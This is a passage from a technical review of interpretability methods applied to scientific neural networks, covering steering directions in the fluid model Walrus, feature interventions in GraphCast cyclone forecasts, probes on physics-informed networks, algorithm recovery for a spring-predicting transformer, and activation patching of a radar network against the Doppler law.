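Zero in the snow cell represents a bare mountain, so setting the cell to zero changes the network's information about snow rather than removing it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, warns that zeroing can cause disturbances that never occur in normal operation. It lists two alternative replacement values, the component's average and the constant that harms the model's performance least. A hydrologist might use the average for the date, which represents an ordinary year.

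The network may also hold a second copy of the quantity. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which a layer stores a quantity y twice, as (y, y), and the probe happens to use the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second. The model's accuracy collapses if the next layer uses the first number, but doesn't change if it uses the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the layer still contains it.

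Jiang found the same thing in real networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After the deletion, a refitted probe was as accurate as before. Jiang then deleted up to 256 directions, refitting the probe each time. Two pretrained language models lost 71% and 89% of their above-chance accuracy, but less than 3% when 256 random directions were deleted instead. So if deleting one snow cell from the river network left the flow unchanged, that would prove very little. Refitting the probe takes little compute and checks whether the snow information is gone.

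### A direction for vortices

To add a feature, researchers first need a direction. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, found several in Walrus without using a probe or an SAE. They ran the model on two groups of shear flows, one with vortices and one that stayed smooth, and recorded the activations after the last processing block. They standardised the activations, averaged them within each group and subtracted:

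Δ = mean(v with vortices) − mean(v without vortices)

Whatever the two groups have in common cancels out. Both groups cover Reynolds numbers from 10,000 to 500,000, so Δ shouldn't simply be a direction for low viscosity. During a new simulation, they added the direction at every position and time step:

v_new = v + s · c · Δ

Here s is the chosen strength and c is a scale factor that depends on the sizes of v and Δ. They then rescaled v_new to the original length of v.

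Suppose there are only two activations, which average (3, 1) with vortices and (1, 1) without, so that Δ = (2, 0). If the current activations are (1, 2) and s · c is 0.5, the addition gives (2, 2) and the rescaling gives about (1.6, 1.6). The second activation falls from 2 to 1.6 even though Δ doesn't involve it. Strong steering therefore weakens everything else the activations represent.

Subtracting the vortex direction at strengths of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 progressively flattened the two large vortices in a flow. Fear and colleagues point out that this could have a trivial explanation. Walrus predicts how the flow will change over each time step, and the simulation starts out smooth, so an intervention that merely stopped Walrus from predicting any change would also leave the flow without vortices.

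They therefore tried the opposite and added the direction to a smooth flow. Strengths of about 0.1 to 0.4 produced small disturbances and the beginnings of rotation, and strengths of 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices, effects that stopping all change could not have produced.

The same method produced two more directions, one for diffusion and one for speed. The diffusion direction came from comparing shear flows that had equal viscosity but tracer diffusion rates differing by a factor of 50. Adding this direction blurred the boundary between the fluids, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. The speed direction came from comparing physically identical simulations sampled at different time intervals. Adding it made a vortex form earlier, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

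They then applied directions from the shear flow to three other systems, usually after averaging Δ over all positions:

- In Rayleigh–Bénard convection, where a fluid is heated from below and cooled from above, adding the vortex direction made convection patterns appear earlier and grow larger. Subtracting it weakened them.
- In a compressible flow of two gases, the vortex direction produced more and larger rotating features, especially along shock fronts. The speed direction moved the shocks faster or slower, depending on its sign.
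- In a Gray–Scott system, two chemicals react and diffuse, and no fluid is moving at all. Adding the vortex direction turned small travelling spots called gliders into spirals.

Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have learned an abstract representation of rotation. The chemical result is the most surprising evidence for this, but Gray–Scott systems also form spirals naturally at other parameter settings. A push in an unrelated direction might also have changed the gliders into one of the system's other patterns. Repeating the experiment with random directions of the same length would show how much the effect depends on the vortex direction.

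### Altered physics or an altered picture

Fear and colleagues ask how Walrus produces a vortex in a flow that shouldn't have one. It might introduce a small, physically valid disturbance and simulate its growth correctly. It might simulate different but self-consistent physics. Or it might only make the output look more like a vortex. They leave the question open, but find it encouraging that all the fields change together and that vortices appear in plausible places, such as along shocks.

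Some of the results fit the cosmetic explanation better, at least for the version of Δ that keeps a separate value for each position. If vortices tend to form in similar places in the original simulations, this version contains something like a picture of an average vortex. Adding Δ would add that picture to the flow, and subtracting it would add the negative. That would explain why subtracting Δ from a shear flow inverted the pressure pattern, when fewer vortices should have flattened it. In convection, adding and subtracting Δ both increased the motion, again with high and low pressure swapped. Averaging Δ over positions removes any such picture, and the inversion in the shear flow then disappeared, although the vortices were smaller even at a strength of 0.7 than they had been at 0.2.

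The tracer doesn't affect the flow in these simulations, so faster diffusion should blur the tracer and leave velocity and pressure unchanged. But adding the diffusion direction also smoothed the velocity and enlarged the areas of low pressure, which Fear and colleagues count as a sign of plausibility. The direction seems to represent something closer to general smoothness, so at least in this case the steered simulation doesn't follow the original equations with one parameter changed.

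The intervention also comes after the last processing block, where only the decoder remains, so Walrus has little computation left to compute the consequences within that time step. The altered flow becomes the input for the next step, but the intervention is then repeated. A useful test would be to steer for a few steps, stop, and continue the simulation in both Walrus and a conventional solver. If steering had produced only the appearance of a vortex, the solver would probably break it up or change it abruptly.

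### Seven storms in GraphCast

Changing a hidden quantity gives more convincing evidence that the model uses it if larger changes have larger effects on the output, unrelated parts of the output stay the same, and related quantities change together as physics requires. A comparable change to something else should not have the same effect.

Gu and Last applied several of these standards to two GraphCast features, one associated with the rising air of deep convection and the other with rotation near the surface. In forecasts of seven tropical cyclones that intensified rapidly, they first lowered each feature to its usual level on storm-free days at the same place and time of year. This reduced the storms' forecast deepening by a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the rotation feature. Lowering control features that were active about as often worldwide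 changed the deepening by less than 0.1 hPa.

That control is weaker than it sounds because the control features were only about 2% as active inside the storms as a group of convection features. Lowering the control features therefore removed almost nothing. A fairer comparison would use features that are as active inside the storms as the convection features but have no known connection with storm strength.

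Gu and Last also amplified the features. The table gives the error in the storm's central pressure, in hPa, for two of the storms.

| Scaling factor | Ida, convection | Haishen, convection | Ida, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 8.9 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| 2.5 | 2.6 | 12.9 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 2.5 |

GraphCast tends to forecast such storms as too weak, so strengthening them reduces the error until they become too strong. Haishen passed that point much sooner than Ida. The response is graded, but the same factor has very different effects in different storms, so a forecaster couldn't use "multiply convection by 2" as a rule.

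Amplifying convection reduced the error by a median of 51% when the best factor was chosen afterwards for each storm. When Gu and Last chose each storm's factor using only the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4 hPa. The same test with the rotation feature gave 2.5 hPa, but simply correcting the reported pressure by the average error in the other storms gave 2.3 hPa. Whether the change improves the forecast matters less for a decomposition, because the aim is to learn whether the forecast depends on the feature, and it clearly does.

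Localisation is harder to judge here because Gu and Last changed the features only within 1,500 kilometres of the storm's starting position. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measures localisation in toy networks by dividing the change in the intended output by the average change in all the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the intervention changed the intended output about as much as it changed the others on average.

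MacMillan and Ouellette's checks on Hurricane Ida remain the most detailed tests of lawfulness. Cheon reports a simpler case in another weather model. Adding a feature that is active during European heatwaves changed the surface temperature and the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface together, as happens in a real blocking high.

*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026), a study of a video-generating model, shows how an experiment can rule out chance. The researchers generated clips of a rolling ball from fixed random seeds and kept only the seeds for which the ball rolled left. They then steered every clip to the right. Since the seed fixes everything else, the intervention must have caused any ball that now rolled right to do so.

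### The terms of an equation

Physics-informed networks are convenient for stricter controls because they are small and the equation is known exactly. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, trained 36 of them, three for each of 12 differential equations. One was Burgers' equation, a simple model of a fluid that forms shocks:

∂u/∂t + u · ∂u/∂x = ν · ∂²u/∂x²

The second term on the left is advection, in which the flow carries itself along. The term on the right is diffusion, in which viscosity ν smooths the flow. A network that represented the equation might hold these terms as separate quantities.

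Patil and colleagues compared each result with *null networks*, which were either untrained or trained on other equations. A smooth curve is easy to read from almost any network, and the null networks give a baseline for how easy. They calculated the physical quantities from independent reference solutions rather than from the network's output. That output is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, so quantities calculated from it would have correlated with the layer automatically.

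In the network trained on Burgers' equation, a linear probe recovered the advection term with an R² of 0.45 and the diffusion term with 0.66. For 95% of the null networks, the scores were below 0.08. Patil and colleagues then wrote down five predictions and the rules for scoring them before training networks on three new equations. All five held, with 23 of 24 individual checks passing. The diffusion term gave the clearest results:

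| Equation | Trained networks, R² | 95th percentile of null networks | Formula using position, time and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers, bell-shaped start | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| Modified Burgers | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Advection–diffusion | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.70 |

The last column tests whether the hidden layer merely repeats the output in another form. A cubic formula using the output could not recover the diffusion term nearly as well as the hidden layer.

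This is strong evidence that the terms are present in the activations, but it is less clear whether the networks use them. Patil and colleagues trained an SAE with 512 features on each network and removed individual features from the hidden layers. When they removed the feature that best matched a quantity, an average of 48% to 49% of the resulting change fell in the fifth of the domain where that quantity was largest. When they removed an unrelated feature with an equally large total effect, only 21% to 26% of the change fell there.

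Much of this difference follows from how Patil and colleagues chose the features. A feature that matches the shock is active at the shock, so removing it mostly changes the activations there. In the last hidden layer, the map of the change is exactly the feature's activity multiplied by a constant, as they acknowledge. In earlier layers, the two maps still have a correlation of 0.76 to 0.91, so the location of the change adds only limited information.

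A more demanding test is whether the network still satisfies its equation after a feature is removed. For the heat equation, the squared equation error was about twice as large after removing a matched feature from the fourth of the five layers as after removing a control feature. For the Schrödinger equation, it was about 3.5 times as large. The two errors were nearly equal for Burgers' equation. For the Fisher–KPP equation, which describes a spreading population, the error was about ten times larger after removing the controls. When a removed feature matched one particular term of the equation, that term changed the most in only about half of the cases, no more often than with controls.

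These mixed results may arise because the network never needs the diffusion term to produce its answer, even though the term is easy to read from its last layer. The network has to return u, and the training program calculates the derivatives of u separately when it measures the equation error.

The networks trained on the Allen–Cahn equation failed to learn it, with an error of 93%, and probes on them did no better than on null networks for any quantity. In a failed network for fast convection, one feature had a correlation of 0.96 with x − 30t, the quantity that determines the correct solution. But x ranges only from −1 to 1, so this quantity depends almost entirely on time. After Patil and colleagues accounted for time, the correlation was −0.04. Without this check, a feature that only tracked time could have been mistaken for one that represented x − 30t.

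### Changing whole layers

In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) present a tool that changes weights instead of activations. The user gives it a graph showing how physical quantities depend on one another. The tool multiplies all the weights in one layer by a random factor averaging about 1.08, measures how much each quantity changes in the output, and repeats this for the other layers. It then links each quantity to the layer that affected it most.

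The tool was applied 100 times to a small network for Burgers' equation. Viscosity was linked to the sixth of seven hidden layers in 69 trials, but it usually changed in the opposite direction from what physics requires. The layer strongly affects the output, but that doesn't mean it controls viscosity. The network was also unlikely to contain a viscosity control, because it was trained at a single viscosity and doesn't receive viscosity as an input.

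The links also depended on the period examined. The training data covered times from 0 to 1. Between 0.5 and 0.8, only two of the seven quantities kept the layer they had been linked to over the full period. Only one did between 1 and 2, where the network was extrapolating and its error rose from 4% to 32%. Patkhedkar and colleagues interpret this as a change in what the layers do. Some of it may be noise, because for every quantity except viscosity, the linked layer had won only 23 to 35 of the original 100 trials. Scaling a whole layer also alters everything the layer computes, so it is a much less precise intervention than changing one feature.

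### Shifting the timing of a wake

Some quantities can't sensibly be scaled, such as the timing of the vortices that a cylinder sheds at regular intervals. A surrogate may predict the right vortices slightly too early or too late. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (Hu, Glatt and Liu, 2026) tried to correct this timing in MeshGraphNet, a graph-network surrogate, without retraining it.

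They looked for pairs of SAE features that rise and fall at the same rate, a quarter of a cycle apart, like a cosine and a sine. If the pair is (cos θ, sin θ), rotating it by an angle φ gives

(cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ, sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ) = (cos(θ + φ), sin(θ + φ))

To move the oscillation forward in its cycle without changing its size, Hu and colleagues reduced each feature's pattern over the mesh to eight components, then rotated these by an angle that could vary smoothly over time. The target was the surrogate's own prediction shifted by eight frames, about a third of a cycle.

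| Method | Reduction in squared velocity error |
|---|---|
| Rotate SAE features | 26.1% |
| Rotate principal components | 16.0% |
| Rotate original activations | 4.1% |
| Add a constant to SAE features | 0.0% |
| Scale SAE features | −118.6% |
| Fix SAE features at a constant | −494.1% |

The rotation worked best with SAE features, though almost three quarters of the error remained. Hu and colleagues reasonably conclude that an intervention has to account for the oscillation. A researcher who only tried adding a constant would have found no effect and might have wrongly decided that the surrogate does not use these features.

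The score of −118.6% for scaling suggests that the optimisation went wrong. Hu and colleagues optimised the scaling factors, and a factor of 1 would have left the prediction unchanged and scored 0%. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how badly scaling performs. The study also covers only one flow and one time shift, and Hu and colleagues chose the settings on the same simulation they used for the final scores.

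A model can also spread direction of motion across more than one feature or pair. In another video model, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) found that steering with one to five probe directions left an average error of more than 50 degrees in the direction of motion, while steering with about 20 reduced it to about 12 degrees. A separate probe measured these errors from the altered activations, so they show how the model stores direction but not whether the video changed.

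### Activations outside their normal range

An intervention can create a combination of activations that no real input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the normal activations fill a disc of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. In the river network, copying a deep snowpack into a run with months of warm, dry weather might create a combination that is just as unnatural.

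Grant and colleagues found such shifts in language models with several common methods, including steering by a difference of means. A shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs, because the output may then change as expected for the wrong reason. Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this in language models with planted pathways that stayed inactive on all ordinary test inputs. Interventions optimised to produce a given answer tended to do so through these pathways. Hu and colleagues also optimised their rotations, but penalised moving the activations far from their original values.

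In Walrus, Fear and colleagues found that a flow already close to forming vortices needed only a small intervention to form them, and its fields stayed reasonable. A flow far from that point needed a much larger one, which completely distorted the velocity and pressure. A small intervention that produces a small, measurable response is therefore better evidence than a large one with a spectacular result. Researchers can also record the normal range of each activation and check whether the altered values stay inside it. Or they can copy activations from a different real run, a method called activation patching, though the disc example shows that copying only some of them can still take the model outside its normal range.

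### Compensation in later layers

Removing the components a model relies on can have a misleadingly small effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a language model that has to choose between two names. It normally scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three components mainly responsible changes this difference by only 0.28, because eight others make up for them.

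The obvious explanation is that the backups switch on when the main components fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is there all along. They varied the strength of a signal gradually in four language models that were judging whether statements were true, and measured what later components contributed:

contribution = constant + slope × signal strength

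Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that was reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, so they opposed the signal even in the unmodified model. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output and a later one subtracts 40% of whatever the first one adds, leaving a net contribution of 6. Removing the first component also removes the opposition, so the output falls by 6 rather than 10. The removal therefore understates what the first component did directly, even though no backup component has become active.

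GraphCast's later layers could oppose or reinforce a change made in layer 8, as happens in language models, though weather models may not behave in exactly the same way. The 2.5 hPa that the convection feature contributes is therefore a net effect. To find out how much comes from the feature itself, researchers would need to measure how each later layer responds at several strengths of the intervention.

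## Recovering the order of steps and the algorithm

An intervention can show that a forecast depends on a hidden quantity, but not how the network calculates that quantity or uses it. Suppose increasing the stored snow represented in a river-forecasting network raises its forecast of May flow. The network might calculate snowmelt as a fixed depth for each degree above freezing or as a fixed fraction of the stored snow each day, and a hydrologist couldn't tell which from this result alone.

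To find the operation, researchers usually guess a method, list the intermediate quantities it calculates, and test whether the activations encode each one. For example, the melt rule first calculates how much snow the day's warmth could melt, even if less than that remains. A network that follows the rule should encode this potential melt in its activations, while a network that calculates melt as a fixed fraction of the stored snow would not need it.

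### Three ways to move a spring forward in time

Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, tried this approach on a mass attached to a spring. Its position x and velocity v obey

dx/dt = v

dv/dt = −ω²x − 2γv

where ω is the frequency of the oscillation and γ is the damping. They gave a network the position and velocity at a series of evenly spaced times and trained it to predict the next pair. The frequency and the time step Δt varied from one series to the next, and the network received neither, so it had to infer what it needed from the earlier points.

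The network was a transformer, which processes sequences with attention heads. Each head calculates positive weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average numbers, known as values, from different positions in the sequence. Small networks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the result at each position separately.

Kantamneni and colleagues thought a transformer was more likely to solve the spring's equation with a numerical method than exactly, as a physicist would, and they considered three such methods. If s is the pair (x, v) and A is the 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−ω², −2γ), the equation is ds/dt = As.

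A *linear multistep method* combines several past states with their rates of change, using fixed coefficients α and β:

sₙ₊₁ = Σⱼ αⱼ sₙ₋ⱼ + Σⱼ βⱼ AΔt sₙ₋ⱼ

The *Taylor expansion method* uses only the latest state, but adds higher powers of AΔt and stops after a chosen number of terms:

sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + AΔt sₙ + (AΔt)² sₙ / 2 + (AΔt)³ sₙ / 6 + …

The *matrix exponential method* uses the sum of all the infinitely many terms, which is exact:

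sₙ₊₁ = exp(AΔt) sₙ

For an undamped spring with a frequency of 1, for example, A turns (x, v) into (v, −x). Applying it repeatedly to a starting state of (1, 0) gives (0, −1), then (−1, 0), then (0, 1). With a time step of 1, first-order Taylor adds only the first of these to the starting state, which gives (1, −1). Third-order Taylor also adds half of the second and a sixth of the third, which gives (0.500, −0.833). The exact answer is (cos 1, −sin 1), or about (0.540, −0.841).

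| Method | Intermediate quantity | Predicted (x, v) | x² + v² (should stay 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Taylor | AΔt | (1, −1) | 2.00 |
| Two-step multistep | AΔt | (0.579, −1.230) | 1.85 |
| Third-order Taylor | Powers of AΔt up to the third | (0.500, −0.833) | 0.94 |
| Matrix exponential | exp(AΔt) | (0.540, −0.841) | 1.00 |

The multistep row uses a common rule, sₙ₊₁ = sₙ + 1.5 AΔt sₙ − 0.5 AΔt sₙ₋₁, with the exact previous state. The approximate methods become much less accurate as the time step grows, and the training data included steps of up to a full oscillation. After a full oscillation the spring is back at (1, 0), but third-order Taylor predicts (−18.7, 35.1). The matrix exponential was therefore the most plausible candidate before anyone looked inside the network.

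### Four criteria and a pretest

Kantamneni and colleagues proposed four criteria for deciding whether a network uses a method:

1. A probe can predict the method's intermediate quantity from the activations.
2. Networks that encode the quantity better also make better predictions.
3. The quantity explains most of the variation in the activations at some point in the network. Here the probe runs in reverse, from the quantity to the activations.
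4. Changing the quantity in the activations changes the output to what the method would give with the new value.

They call the first two correlational, the third weakly causal and the fourth strongly causal. The third isn't really causal, because it involves no intervention. A layer could consist almost entirely of a quantity that later layers don't use, like the snow cell with no connection to the flow.

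They developed the criteria on an easier task. Each series contained pairs of numbers related by y = wx, with a different w for each series, and the network had to predict y for a new x. The obvious intermediate quantity is w. They trained 25 transformers with one to five layers and tried to make each one answer as if w were 0.5. The intervention worked fully in 4, worked partly in 5 and failed in 16. Two of the partial successes had encoded w², so their outputs matched both w = 0.5 and w = −0.5, which have the same square.

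The low success rate matters because a failed intervention doesn't necessarily rule the method out, contrary to the paper's claim that the third and fourth criteria hold "if and only if" a network uses it. The probe may have found only one of several copies of w, or the network may have used another method. Many of the smaller networks didn't seem to encode w at all, which would explain some of the failures. The pretest can't separate these explanations, so a successful intervention is much more informative than a failed one.

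### Results for the spring

In the table, the first number in each cell is for springs without damping and the second is for damped ones that still oscillate.

| Criterion | Linear multistep | Taylor (third power) | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe, R² | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.67 / 0.25 | 0.84 / 0.54 |
| Correlation of encoding with performance | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.74 / 0.39 | 0.89 / 0.44 |
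| Variation explained in the activations | 0.42 / 0.15 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.78 / 0.16 |
| Share of networks passing the intervention | 0.44 / – | 0.44 / – | 0.72 / – |

Without damping, the matrix exponential does best on every criterion. To test the last criterion, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the activations at one point in the network with activations rebuilt from the intermediate quantity alone. A network passed if it still predicted better than always guessing the average. With the matrix exponential, 18 of 25 networks passed. This test is easy to pass, but the errors were also about ten times smaller than with the other methods. In a second test, which is closer to the criterion as stated, they rebuilt the activations in two networks with a different time step and checked whether the predictions matched it. The matrix exponential again did best.

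The other two methods also score well above zero. The networks could be using several methods at once, or they could be using only the matrix exponential, which may be enough to produce these scores. Kantamneni and colleagues tested the second, simpler explanation by creating artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone and probing them for the other methods' quantities. The scores were close to those of the real networks, which makes sense because exp(AΔt) is itself a sum of powers of AΔt. The test takes little compute and would be useful wherever the candidate methods are mathematically related.

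With damping, the evidence for any of the methods is weak, since all three together explain less than a quarter of the variation in the activations. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may use a method that wasn't on the list, or that they need less precision because a damped spring soon settles at zero. Networks trained only on springs that oscillate as they settle could also predict springs with so much damping that they never oscillate. The exact solution has sines and cosines when the spring oscillates but only exponentials when it doesn't, so a network that had learned the first formula would probably have failed on the second kind of spring. This suggests that the networks use some numerical method, but doesn't show which one.

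### One method, several possible quantities

The criteria assume that each method has a unique intermediate quantity. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves give an example where this assumption fails. Suppose x₁ = 2, y₁ = 6 and x₂ = 5, and a network has to predict y₂. It can get 15 by calculating w = y₁/x₁ = 3 and multiplying by x₂, or by calculating x₂/x₁ = 2.5 and multiplying by y₁. A network that uses the second method never needs w, although it solves the same equation.

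The spring has a similar alternative. Without damping, its positions satisfy

xₙ₊₁ = 2 cos(ωΔt) · xₙ − xₙ₋₁

and its velocities follow the same rule. In the example above, the previous position was 0.5403, so the next is 1.0806 × 1 − 0.5403 = 0.5403. This rule is exact for any time step, but it needs only one number where the matrix exponential needs a whole matrix. It wasn't among the three candidates. It's also hard to distinguish from the matrix exponential with a probe, because two of the matrix's four entries are cos(ωΔt), exactly half of the number in the rule. The other two entries are sin(ωΔt)/ω and −ω sin(ωΔt), which the rule never uses. Separate probe scores for those two entries would be a better test of which method the network follows.

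A network's design can sometimes rule out a method before anyone trains a probe. Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, studied a simplified transformer in which a single attention head makes the whole prediction. The head averages past positions using only positive weights, so it can't add one position and subtract another. They tested it on a lightly damped spring, whose next position can be calculated from the previous two by multiplying each by a coefficient and adding the results. When the spring was stiff enough for both coefficients to be negative, the network reproduced its motion by flipping the sign of the average. With a softer spring, the coefficients had opposite signs, and the network failed. A network with two heads could reproduce the motion. Most transformers have several heads and other layers, so this limit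 rarely applies to them.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits did so accurately, but had learned piecemeal rules that implied a different law of gravitation for different slices of the data. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues trained transformers on simplified orbits and compared two methods the networks might use to predict them. In Newton's method, the network calculates the gravitational force at the planet's current position and uses it to work out the next position. In Kepler's, it fits an ellipse to all the past positions and continues along the curve.

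Networks given only the two latest positions encoded the force almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. Those given 100 positions encoded the parameters of the ellipse, with an R² of about 0.998. But probes also recovered each quantity from the other kind of network, with an R² of about 0.9. The force depends only on the planet's position, which every network receives as input, so a probe can recover much of it whether or not the network uses it. If only one method had been tested, an R² of 0.9 would have looked like strong support for it. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so even the near-perfect scores don't show that the networks use these quantities. The networks given 100 positions also made better predictions, so higher accuracy didn't mean that a network had learned Newton's law.

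### Copying activations between runs

Researchers can also search for *circuits*, which are subsets of a network's components that carry out a given part of its computation. They do this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, and they don't need to specify every quantity first.

For the river network, a hydrologist could choose a snowy winter with a warm May, which produces a flood, and a dry winter with a cold May, which doesn't. Copying a component from the flood run into the dry run tests whether it is *sufficient* to produce the flood, and copying it the other way tests whether it is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two tests are not symmetric.

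Suppose one component represents the snow and another the warmth, and a flood needs both. Copying either one from the flood run into the dry run produces no flood because the other is still missing, so the sufficiency test finds neither. Copying either one from the dry run into the flood run prevents the flood, so the necessity test finds both. If the network instead holds two copies of the snow information and needs only one, each copy is sufficient and neither is necessary.

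Patching also helps show the order of steps. If a later component represents meltwater, copying it into the dry run should be enough to make the model predict a flood, because that component already reflects the snow and warmth. To check that the snow acts through the meltwater and not by another route, a hydrologist can use *path patching*, which copies only what one component passes to another and leaves everything else unchanged.

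Patching results depend heavily on the two inputs. If the soil is equally wet in both years, patching can't identify the components that process soil moisture, however important they are. Heimersheim and Nanda also caution that a circuit found this way may not be the smallest one that works.

### A radar network and the Doppler law

Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, combined a proposed law with activation patching. Their network is a transformer with 3.2 million parameters that takes the positions of 53 reflective markers on a walking person and predicts what a radar would record. Radar waves that bounce off a moving body shift in frequency according to the Doppler law:

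f = 2v / λ

Here v is the body's radial velocity, its speed directly towards or away from the radar, and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 5 centimetres, a person approaching at 1 metre per second shifts the frequency by 40 hertz. The network receives positions and returns a spectrum, which gives the power at each frequency. If the network calculates radial velocity, it does so as an intermediate quantity.

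The law takes velocities and returns frequencies, so it can't be compared with the network directly. Chen and colleagues connect them with what they call *bridges*. The input bridge calculates each marker's distance r from the radar and converts it to radial velocity:

vₜ = (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ₋₁) / 2Δt

The output bridges reduce each side to a single frequency. For the network, this is the average frequency of the spectrum, weighted by power. For the law, it is the average of the markers' Doppler frequencies, weighted by the area of the body each marker represents.

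They then changed the recorded movement by multiplying its radial part by a factor α and keeping the sideways part. If α is 0.5, the law's frequency halves. If α is −1, the person moves away instead of approaching, and the frequency changes sign. To measure the response m(α), they fitted a straight line through zero to the new frequencies plotted against the original ones. The law's response is close to α itself, and the consistency score measures how closely the network's response follows it:

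M = 1 − Σ (m_network − m_law)² / Σ (m_law − average m_law)²

where both sums run over the values of α. Suppose α takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the network responds with −0.9, 0 and 0.9. The score is 1 − 0.02/2 = 0.99. A network that ignored the change would respond with 1 every time and score 1 − 5/2 = −1.5.

The radar can measure velocities up to 2.6 metres per second, and the fastest body movement in the training data was 2.24. Chen and colleagues therefore set the domain of validity at values of α between −1.16 and 1.16. The network scored 0.988 within this range but no longer followed the law closely outside it. The score compares the network's new output with its own original output, so a network whose frequencies were all 20% too high could still score a perfect 1. The score tests whether frequency is proportional to velocity, but not whether the constant is 2/λ.

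### Half of the components

Chen and colleagues could patch 18 components of the network, each an attention head or an MLP. Half belong to a spatial part, which combines markers, and half to a temporal part, which combines frames. To test whether a circuit was sufficient, they ran the network on the original movement and copied in only the circuit's activations from the run with the altered movement. To test whether it was necessary, they instead copied in the activations of every component outside the circuit. They built the circuit by repeatedly adding the component that most improved the sufficiency score, then removed any that weren't needed, and checked necessity only after that.

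| Components in the circuit | Score with only the circuit patched | Score with everything else patched | Score with the circuit patched from a random recording window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | −0.90 | −0.83 |
| 4 | 0.64 | −1.44 | −1.12 |
| 5 | 0.75 | −2.09 | −1.40 |
| 6 | 0.81 | −2.20 | −1.53 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −2.51 | −2.06 |

Nine of the 18 components recover 91% of the original 0.988. The control in the last column shows that copying activations into the right components works only if they come from the matching movement.

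The 91% is easier to interpret when measured from the score with no patching. Without patching, the network's response is 1 for every α, which gives a score of about −2.2 if the values of α are evenly spaced. From that baseline, the nine components cover about 97% of the distance to 0.988, and the first three, the temporal MLP and two temporal attention heads, cover about 85%. The other six components matter, but most of the response to velocity passes through these three.

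Chen and colleagues then used probes to find where radial velocity appears. Just before temporal attention, a probe recovered almost none of it, with an R² of 0.019. No attention head in the circuit scored above 0.213 alone, but all of them together reached 0.761. The joint probe's larger number of activations can't be the main reason for its higher score, because the probe before attention had 256 activations and still failed. The temporal MLP scored 0.556, which fell to nearly zero when they replaced the attention output with its average. This suggests that the velocity information enters through the attention heads jointly, rather than through any single head, and then passes to the MLP.

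The heads could produce this effect in two ways. A change in movement alters the values a head averages and can also alter its attention pattern, the weights that determine which frames contribute most. Chen and colleagues patched the values and patterns separately for all the heads in the circuit. Copying only the patterns gave a score of 0.64, while copying only the values gave −0.32. The pattern mattered more in five of the six temporal heads.

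This result is surprising because a network could simply compare the same two frames every time, subtracting the early distance from the later one and dividing by the time between them. If a person is 5.0 metres from the radar and 4.9 metres away a tenth of a second later, their speed is 1 metre per second. Such a network would have fixed attention patterns, and the values would carry the whole effect. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network instead chooses which frames to compare, with short gaps for fast movement and long gaps for slow movement. The two heads in the core fit this idea, since one concentrates on the earliest frames and the other on the latest. A direct test would check whether the gap shrinks as the person speeds up, which the paper's average attention maps can't show.

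Under the Doppler law, a person moving sideways at a constant distance from the radar produces almost no shift. When Chen and colleagues removed the radial movement and scaled only the sideways part, the network's response stayed small, as expected. When the movement was reversed, the circuit stopped following the law at smaller negative values of α than the full network did, so some components outside the circuit may help with the change of sign.

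*LAWFUL* is the most complete test so far of whether a network's components carry out a known law, but the law is linear, and the researchers supplied it in advance. They also reduced each spectrum to its average frequency. A walking person's arms and legs move at different speeds from the torso, which spreads the spectrum out, and other components might produce that spread. The nine components therefore explain only how the network shifts the average frequency.

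### The order of steps in protein folding

Patching has also recovered an order of steps in much larger scientific models. ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. All three contain a long series of blocks that update two sets of activations. The *sequence representation* has a list of numbers for each amino acid, and the *pair representation* has one for each pair.

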